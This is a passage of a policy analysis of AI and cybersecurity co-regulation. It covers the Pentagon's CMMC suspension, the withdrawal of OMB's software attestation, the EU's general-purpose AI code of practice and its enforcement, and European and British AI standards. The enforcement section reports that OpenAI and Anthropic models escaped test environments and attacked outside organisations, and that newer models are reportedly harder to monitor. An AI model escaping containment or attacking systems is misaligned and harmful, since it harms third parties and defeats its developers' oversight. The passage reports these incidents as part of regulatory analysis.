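On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase and set up a task force to review the programme. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed the cost, the shortage of assessors and a complicated timetable, which she said were driving small businesses and newcomers away from defence contracts (MeriTalk, *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*, 2026). The SBA (2026), which had pressed the Pentagon on behalf of small firms for months, praised the decision. Under a memo issued on 3 September, contracting officers had to remove requirements for private assessment.

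The contract clause is still in force. The Department of War's *About CMMC* (2026) states that the department will enforce SP 800-171 through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". Contractors must meet the same security requirements as before, but most now need only assess their own compliance, as they did when the inspector general found the gaps in 2019.

The Pentagon asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Davies said that over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is unsurprising, since companies would have had to pay for the assessments. *CMMC's Path Forward* (Beal, 2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, relays Federal News Network's reporting on internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defence suppliers. Respondents often mentioned software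 licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion about which information needed protection, and some mentioned assessors' fees. If those summaries are accurate, the suspension removed one cost among several and left most of the others in place, because they come from the requirements themselves.

Confusion about which information is sensitive may be the easiest problem to solve. Witnesses at the November hearing said the government marks documents inconsistently, so companies sometimes secure a whole package when only a small part is sensitive. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said that engineering drawings cannot be neatly divided and that specialist suppliers, such as heat-treatment firms, need to see them. If those suppliers cannot meet the requirements, the Pentagon may lose skills that are already scarce. Lattie said the task force had also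 concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies affected.

By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The steps Beal lists are clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security schemes, a move to NIST's third revision, and a narrower restart of the second phase. The Pentagon had approved none of them.

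Canada, by contrast, began requiring its defence suppliers to assess themselves in the summer of 2026 and plans to require outside assessment for some contracts from spring 2027, according to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026). The middle level of the Canadian programme has 98 requirements, so it will be a fairly close comparison if the American programme stays suspended.

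### The software attestation

The White House Office of Management and Budget tried a lighter version of the same idea with software. In September 2022, after several serious cyberattacks, it told federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers, before using their products, that they followed certain secure development practices. The practices came from a NIST framework, and a presidential order of May 2021 had guided their selection, according to *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* by Steve Lipner, who directs SAFECode, an industry group for software security. In March 2024 the White House approved a standard form, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

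On 23 January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement. Its director, Russell Vought, said the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). He also said it had distracted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored the danger of insecure hardware. The attestation form is now optional, and Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) notes that each agency will set its own terms. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) expects this to create more uncertainty for sellers, who may face different demands from each agency.

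Lipner disputes the charge that the form was burdensome. SAFECode's main complaint had been that it covered only some of the practices in the NIST framework, and Lipner argues that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework anyway. His argument is less reassuring about companies without such a programme, which were the ones the government most needed to reach. The charge that the process was unproven is harder to answer, because agencies had used the standard form for less than two years and nobody can tell from a signed form whether the software became safer.

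The software requirement was also easier to remove than the defence clause. It rested on memoranda, so another memorandum was enough to end it. The Biden administration had planned to write the form into the federal procurement regulations, which would have protected it better, but the Trump administration had already dropped that plan, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). The defence clause is in the regulations, and an act of Congress backs CMMC. The Pentagon could postpone the assessments quickly, but it did not change contractors' duty under the clause.

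### AI as a government purchase

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to extend this approach to AI by writing a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover dangers such as tampering and theft, and the Pentagon must impose it on suppliers through its procurement rules. The act tells officials to build on existing schemes, including NIST's guidelines and CMMC. Seven months after the act became law, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments. A framework built on CMMC as it now stands would rely mainly on AI companies' own statements about their security.

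Contract terms for AI can also serve aims that have little to do with security. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to require suppliers of large language models to meet principles of factual accuracy and political neutrality. The budget office issued implementing instructions in December 2025, a month before it withdrew the software attestation. So the government was willing to add conditions for software suppliers on subjects it cared about.

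Any contract condition on testing AI models needs an agreed test. In March 2026 CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, began working on ways to evaluate AI systems with the General Services Administration, which buys common goods and services for federal agencies (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If they produce a sound method, agencies could put it into contracts, much as the Pentagon did with SP 800-171.

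Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports the Government Accountability Office's findings on the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI. In February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to share good practice among the military's branches did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The office does not inspect suppliers' computer security, so these findings are only indirect evidence of how well the Pentagon could check it. But a buyer this short of specialists would find it hard to challenge a frontier developer's account of its own model.

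The government's purchases are also small compared with the developers' other revenue. In mid-2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue was running at $10 billion a year, so the full $200 million, even if spent in a single year, would have added about 2 per cent.

The earlier calculation shows which conditions a developer would accept. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer makes $100 million a year from government contracts and $5 billion from other customers. It would spend $20 million on separate, well-guarded computers for government work, or on extra tests. But a condition that delayed every new model by a month might cost it about $400 million in private business, so it would do better to give up the government contracts. The government can probably use procurement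 to secure the copies of a model that it uses, and it can pay for evaluations. Procurement gives it much less power over how a company trains its models or when the company releases them to the public.

The threat to stop buying must also be believable. The Pentagon has about 200,000 suppliers, yet it suspended outside assessment because it feared losing some. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and the Pentagon is trying to adopt AI faster, so it would be more reluctant to turn one of them away than to lose a machine shop.

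The government may also influence AI developers indirectly, through defence contractors. Under the existing clause, a contractor that stores covered defence information with an outside cloud provider must make sure the provider meets federal security requirements. The same condition would presumably apply when an engineer uploads a controlled drawing to an AI model that runs on a developer's servers. A developer that wants defence manufacturers as customers would then have to meet those requirements, even if it sold nothing to the Pentagon. The condition would protect the drawing, but it would not require anyone to test whether the model could help an attacker.

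## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, whereas the Pentagon could impose security rules only on companies that wanted its business. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The Act states the companies' duties in broad terms, and thirteen outside experts finished a code of practice in July 2025 that fills in the details. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but all must obey the Act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces.

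### What Article 56 sets up

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider (a company that puts a model on the market) to document its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training material. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. These providers must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

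Lawmakers wrote these articles in a hurry. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A year later France, Germany and Italy objected to "un-tested norms" for such models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Negotiators from the EU institutions then added codes of practice to the Act in closed talks. The result is closer to co-regulation than to self-regulation, since a public authority organises the drafting, assesses the text and enforces the legal duties that the code helps companies meet.

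Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office encourages and assists the drafting of codes of practice. Model providers may take part, while campaign groups, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process". The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assess whether the code covers the duties adequately and publish their view. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU through a formal legal act. The Act does not define that phrase, but it probably means companies could no longer comply in any other way.

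Article 56 also let the Commission write common rules itself if nobody finished a code in time or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Unlike the carriers in the container case, companies here knew what would follow a failure. A company that disliked the draft had less reason to wreck the process, because the Commission's own rules might have suited it even less.

### How thirteen experts wrote the text

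The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting online on 30 September. The AI Office divided the work among four groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered the most capable models, with one group on identifying and assessing their risks, one on reducing those risks by technical means, and one on how companies should manage them internally.

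According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office selected each group's chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid. Most had a background in computer science or AI policy, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford, Oxford and the University of Montréal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, Matthias Samwald the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake the group on internal management.

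The chairs drafted the AI code themselves, which is unusual. Companies write the EU's codes on data protection and online platforms, and the committees that write European standards have to reach consensus. The American telephone council also works by consensus, and its practices were often too vague to enforce. The chairs of the AI code did not need consensus and adopted rules that some participants rejected.

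The chairs' freedom was limited because a code that no company signed, or that the Commission rejected, would have been useless. The AI Office also gave them legal advice throughout, and it wrote the template for summarising training data rather than leaving it to the chairs. Every provider must fill in that template, whether or not it signs the code.

| Version | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
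| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages, with the first examples of performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments, 16 of them only for the most capable models; no performance indicators |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three separate chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

Participants commented on each version. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, so the final text was more than two months late. The code was still finished much faster than the Pentagon's certification rules.

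The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the performance indicators, which would have given companies measurable targets, and tightened the reporting commitments. As a result, the AI Office now has to judge long documents when it might have checked figures instead.

### From framework to release

The safety and security chapter has ten commitments and applies only to companies with the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

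A signatory starts by writing a safety and security framework, much like the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the framework to explain how the company assesses and reduces risks, how much risk it accepts, and who is responsible. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must review the framework every year, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on it.

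Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks of comparable scale and write scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm.

To analyse risks, the company gathers outside information, such as past incidents and what rival models can do, and then tests its own model. The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art". The chapter doesn't require any particular method, but its examples include question sets, attempts to make the model misbehave, and studies that compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The company must also let testers explore freely, since a fixed list of questions can miss an ability nobody expected. It then estimates how likely and how severe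 the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a single word such as "moderate", so the AI Office may find it hard to compare two companies.

To decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, the company sorts the risk into tiers that it defines itself, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, partly because testers may miss some of what a model can do. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before releasing it. A company can easily meet this commitment by setting lenient tiers, although it must justify them to the AI Office.

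**Safeguards and security.** The company chooses its own safeguards, such as filtering training data, monitoring use or releasing the model first to vetted customers. These must withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. The company also sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop from stealing the model. They must include outside criminals and its own employees, but the chapter does not set a level of protection against foreign governments. An appendix lists security measures, and a company that departs from one must use an alternative that achieves the same purpose. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

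By the time it releases the model, the company gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the report to include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's output from each test, which readers can use to check whether the scores are plausible. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately supplies a shorter version and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. It normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

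**Responsibility inside the company.** Under the chapter, companies commit to separating the managers who run research and products from the people who check them. For example, a company can satisfy this commitment by giving a board committee oversight of the risks and appointing a senior risk officer who does not also run research or product development.

**Incidents.** A signatory must report serious incidents involving its model to the AI Office. The deadline for the first report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and it depends on the harm:

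| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Unresolved cases need an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the case's resolution. The European deadlines for the worst cases are shorter than the 15 days California allows for critical safety incidents. The AI Office could use these reports as the FCC used outage reports.

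### How the wording on outside testing changed

The change to the commitment on outside evaluators matters for the whole chapter because only outsiders can test a company's model without having a stake in its release.

Under the first draft, companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by testers such as the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to the news site The Decoder. The draft listed no exceptions.

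The final text still requires qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is, for the risk in question, about as safe as, or safer than, a model that has already been through the full process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It must justify using either exception in its report to the AI Office. The second exception allows for the kind of shortage that troubled the Pentagon's programme, but a company with little interest in finding an evaluator may not search very hard.

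The final text is also more detailed about outside evaluation after release. The company must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, evaluators must be able to read that too. The company may not take legal action against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, and it normally cannot delay the publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms protect researchers who might otherwise fear a lawsuit or lose access after an unflattering result.

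It is unclear from the public record who asked for the exceptions. The chairs promised not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees. Companies clearly stood to benefit from the exceptions, but the chairs also had a legal reason to include them. The Decoder pointed out that the Act did not provide for outside tests of this kind, and a code that explains the Act cannot safely require much more than the Act does.

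Officials have since described the duty more firmly than the text does. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If The Decoder's reading is right, the obligation comes mostly from the code, and a company that had not signed it could argue that testing by its own staff was enough.

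### What a signature is worth

Following the code does not give companies the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. A signatory can use the code to show that it obeys the Act, but the Commission may still find a breach, because following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to its opening page. The Commission can also replace this arrangement later, because under the Act the code is a stopgap until European standards bodies write a harmonised standard.

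For companies that sign the code, the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they keep to it, so they know what an inspector will look for. It may also take their efforts into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and can expect more requests for information. The FCC gave telephone companies a similar choice in its 911 rule.

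The code had to be approved before it could have this effect, and the Act is unclear about how. Article 56 mentions both an assessment by the AI Office and the AI Board and a formal act by the Commission. Eight days after the code appeared, the Commission said the assessment was enough. The AI Office and the Board published favourable assessments on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

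### Who signed

Twenty-six companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 names, including Anthropic. Many of them are small firms that are unlikely to train a model near the threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

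Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". It still has to obey the Act. The big Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government objected for a different reason, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

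The American complaint has some merit. The duties in Article 55 apply to a company whether or not it signs, and a company that refuses faces more questions and perhaps a larger fine. But Meta's refusal shows that a large company can take that risk. The list of signatories also suggests that the chairs asked for little that the leading American developers found intolerable. Several of them already had safety frameworks before the drafting began, and for them the main change was having to show a regulator the unredacted documents.

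### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office held technical discussions with companies about how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these discussions as still the AI Office's preferred tool, with formal powers reserved for cases where they fail.

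Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model for testing, and to require a company to reduce a risk. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or ask it to withdraw a model from the European market. A regulation on how the Commission conducts these tests and proceedings for fines came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

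The AI Office also gained an advisory panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and a secure channel for employees to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The chairs had asked for such a reporting channel when they published the code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, had found the earlier supervision very cooperative and read the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expected companies to have their paperwork in order. One set of questions concerned safety and, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*,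 covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other set concerned copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published proper summaries nor taken part in the discussions.

Virkkunen said about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions, but that may be the total for both sets. Some recipients were Chinese, so companies cannot avoid the AI Office's attention by not signing the code. The AI Office also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work.

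The requests followed serious incidents over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Virkkunen said both companies had reported their incidents to the AI Office, but she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

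That admission shows a limit of incident reporting. The code's deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, and an AI developer may not notice that an agent has entered somebody else's computer. The code's preamble anticipates part of this problem, warning that companies may lose relevant information unless they keep records before anything goes wrong.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal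 proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The case could be legally awkward because the models escaped during testing, and the Act exempts some research activity. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes at all. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

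The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to assess risks and report serious incidents throughout development, including before release. The Commission might therefore find it easier to show that a signatory broke the code than that it broke the law. But the code only helps companies demonstrate compliance with the Act, so a breach would not automatically justify a fine.

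### Whether companies do what they signed

The Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed the code and are implementing it. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. Neither statement is an independent check, and the AI Office has not publicly judged any company's framework.

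Outsiders have trouble making the comparison because the AI Office receives the full frameworks and model reports, while the public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary under the code. A reader of a published framework can see whether it has risk tiers and names a responsible manager, but not whether the company ran the tests properly or kept to its own safety margin.

Three campaign and research groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, made a broader version of this complaint in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. They wrote that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Pentagon's experience with self-assessment supports their argument.

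Even an honest company may be unsure what it has promised, because much of the chapter relies on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state-of-the-art". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers a single commitment, the one about responsibility inside the company. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule, as a court would with a statute, and ends with a detailed checklist for companies. This commitment is one of the more concrete in the chapter and draws on established practice in other dangerous industries. A checklist for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon would be much harder to write.

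The vague wording has the advantage that a company promising state-of-the-art tests has to improve them as methods improve, without anybody amending the code. The Pentagon's programme cannot adapt this way because it is tied to one revision of a NIST text. But "state-of-the-art" works as a rule only if somebody decides what it currently means. The companies will also have a say in that decision, because the AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that is supposed to apply the code consistently.

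### Objections to the code

Providers' access to the chairs caused concern during the drafting. Providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants met them in large online meetings where few could speak. Supporters reply that Article 56 gives providers a stronger role than anyone else, that only providers have to follow the code, and that they know the technology best. According to the European Commission, the AI Office shared minutes of the workshops with all participants, and before the last round the chairs planned extra workshops for campaign groups and for companies that build on other firms' models.

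These answers are reasonable, but they do not show how much the companies gained. The chairs dropped the performance indicators and added exceptions to the rule on outside testing, as one would expect companies to want. But they kept the protections for outside evaluators and the duty to hold back a model with unacceptable risks. Leading members of the European Parliament, who had followed each draft, concluded that the text retained "core protections" despite "intense lobbying".

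A deeper objection is that the drafting handed political decisions to technical experts. One such decision is how much risk of a disaster the public should accept in return for better AI, the kind of question that the EU institutions' 2003 test kept out of co-regulation. The code leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable and to justify its decision. The chairs therefore did not have to set a number, which they had no mandate to do, but a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release makes the first judgement, and the AI Office reviews it in private.

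The choice of which risks to cover was also political. The chairs decided, for example, that every signatory must assess whether its models could help with cyberattacks, but they put threats to fundamental rights in a wider category that companies consider case by case. The AI Office seemed uneasy about this part of the work, and it added a note to the second draft saying that the discussion of what counts as systemic risk "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines.

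The chairs said that they had made "difficult trade-offs" within "challenging legal constraints". Their defenders can add that the Commission and elected governments, through the AI Board, endorsed the code within three weeks, but nobody held a formal vote on the text. Because the chairs wrote the code, the companies decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the Board endorsed it, each can blame the others if it proves too weak.

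Companies, by contrast, complain that the code is too burdensome. The chairs' main reply is that they wrote the safety chapter on the assumption that only five to 15 companies would have to follow it. They also let smaller companies file less detailed reports. They acknowledged that the complaint could become justified, because by some estimates hundreds of models will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them far behind the frontier. When they published the code, they urged the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to raise the threshold or find a better measure.

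They were also worried about the regulator's staffing. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team responsible for the Act to 200, and they wanted the Commission to hire faster and pay more. They pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly and paying well above normal government rates, although it had no regulation to enforce. The AI Office has to judge whether a company's tests were good enough, so it needs people who could have run those tests.

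## European and British technical standards for AI

Unlike the general-purpose code, the European standards now in preparation cover the part of the AI Act on high-risk systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps the police, and AI that keeps products such as lifts and medical devices safe. The first of these standards took almost three and a half years to gain legal effect. Britain published a short code on the security of AI in January 2025, and it became a European standard within a year. The British code moved faster partly because much less depended on it.

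### From request to Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write AI standards. Experts apply to join through their national body. More than 160 people attended the committee's meeting in Stavanger in May 2025, in person or online, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Commission officials attend meetings as observers but do not draft the standards.

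In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Another was quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its AI. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared later that year, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the AI Act, so CEN and CENELEC had to write a new one, EN 18286.

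One of JTC 21's working groups drafted the standard and sent it out for public comment on 30 October 2025, according to *prEN 18286*, an entry in iTeh Standards' online catalogue. At this stage, called the enquiry, national bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote on the draft. Formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, nearly six months before the due date listed in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

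EN 18286 was still an ordinary voluntary standard. The Commission had to check whether it reflected the law, with help from hired outside consultants. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* names Ernst & Young as the contractor that supplies them. An annex to each harmonised standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, so the Commission, and later a court, can see which duties the standard covers. EN 18286 gave companies a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026.

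Some announcements were premature. BSI told British companies on 23 July, in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), that the standard provided a presumption of conformity with the Act. The standard did not provide one until twelve weeks later, and then only for one article.

### What the presumption is worth

That article is Article 17, on quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. For example, if a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286, a national authority that thinks its procedures are inadequate must prove it.

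A company can have an excellent procedure for testing its software and still sell software that discriminates. The presumption would not help the company if a rejected applicant showed that the software marked down women. That complaint concerns the system's data and accuracy, which Article 17 does not settle and other standards are supposed to cover.

The general-purpose code carries no such presumption, and the EU widened the difference in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity, on the ground that their legal effect is limited anyway.

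Harmonised standards can also spare a manufacturer an outside assessment, because some product laws let manufacturers that follow them assess their own goods. The amended Act allows this for a product containing high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications written by the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for such systems. EN 18286 covers none of these requirements. No manufacturer could use this route yet, although the duties for these products do not start until August 2028.

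### Late standards and a later law

EN 18286 is the only standard that the Commission has cited for the AI Act. In July 2026 Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website on standards, counted 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in preparation. The published ones include background reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. Three of the most important drafts had reached the enquiry by the summer:

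| Draft | Subject | Enquiry began | Expected publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | May 2026 | Not given |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, meaning the records a system keeps of its own operation | 28 May 2026 | May 2027 |

The cybersecurity draft reached this stage eight months late (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*), and the logging draft fifteen months late (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the risk management draft.

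The standards were late partly because the Commission requested them fourteen months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, so the committee began work while the law's wording could still change. The original deadline was April 2025. According to a timeline from the Council of the European Union, a new request in 2025 moved it to August 2026, the month the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. Even if the committee had met the new deadline, companies would have had no time to put the standards into practice. The consensus procedure also slowed the work, as did the subject, because engineers can agree far more easily on how much weight a lift cable should hold than on how closely a person should supervise an algorithm.

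CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies' governing boards took in October 2025. The boards asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed the committee to skip the final vote on a draft that did well in the enquiry and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. A company could then gain legal protection from a standard with known faults that nobody had yet corrected. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, but according to the dates in the catalogue, the cybersecurity and logging standards will miss that target.

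Lawmakers instead postponed the deadline for the high-risk rules. The Commission first proposed to apply them once standards and other support were ready, or on a set date if that came first, as the ETUC newsletter reported in December 2025. That would have given companies on the committee a reason to work slowly, since a late standard would have postponed their own duties. The final law has fixed dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

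| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 and the Commission again takes about three months to cite it, companies will still have only roughly three months to adopt it before the rules apply.

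The postponement also means the law will cover fewer systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt from most of them until its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling copies of the same type. So a company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can avoid duties that would have applied under the old timetable. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

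### Britain's shorter route

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025, after consulting on a draft in 2024. The code builds on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies abroad issued in November 2023. The government then took the code to ETSI, one of Europe's three recognised standards organisations.

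ETSI published the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which needed only the agreement of ETSI's own members. It then put a revised version to the national standards bodies and published it as a European standard, EN 304 223, dated December 2025. The thirteen principles follow the life of an AI system:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Teach staff about threats to AI; design for security as well as performance; assess threats and manage risks; keep people responsible for the system |
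| Development | Identify and protect assets such as models and data; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test the system |
| Deployment | Tell users and other affected people what they need to know |
| Maintenance | Issue security updates; monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly |

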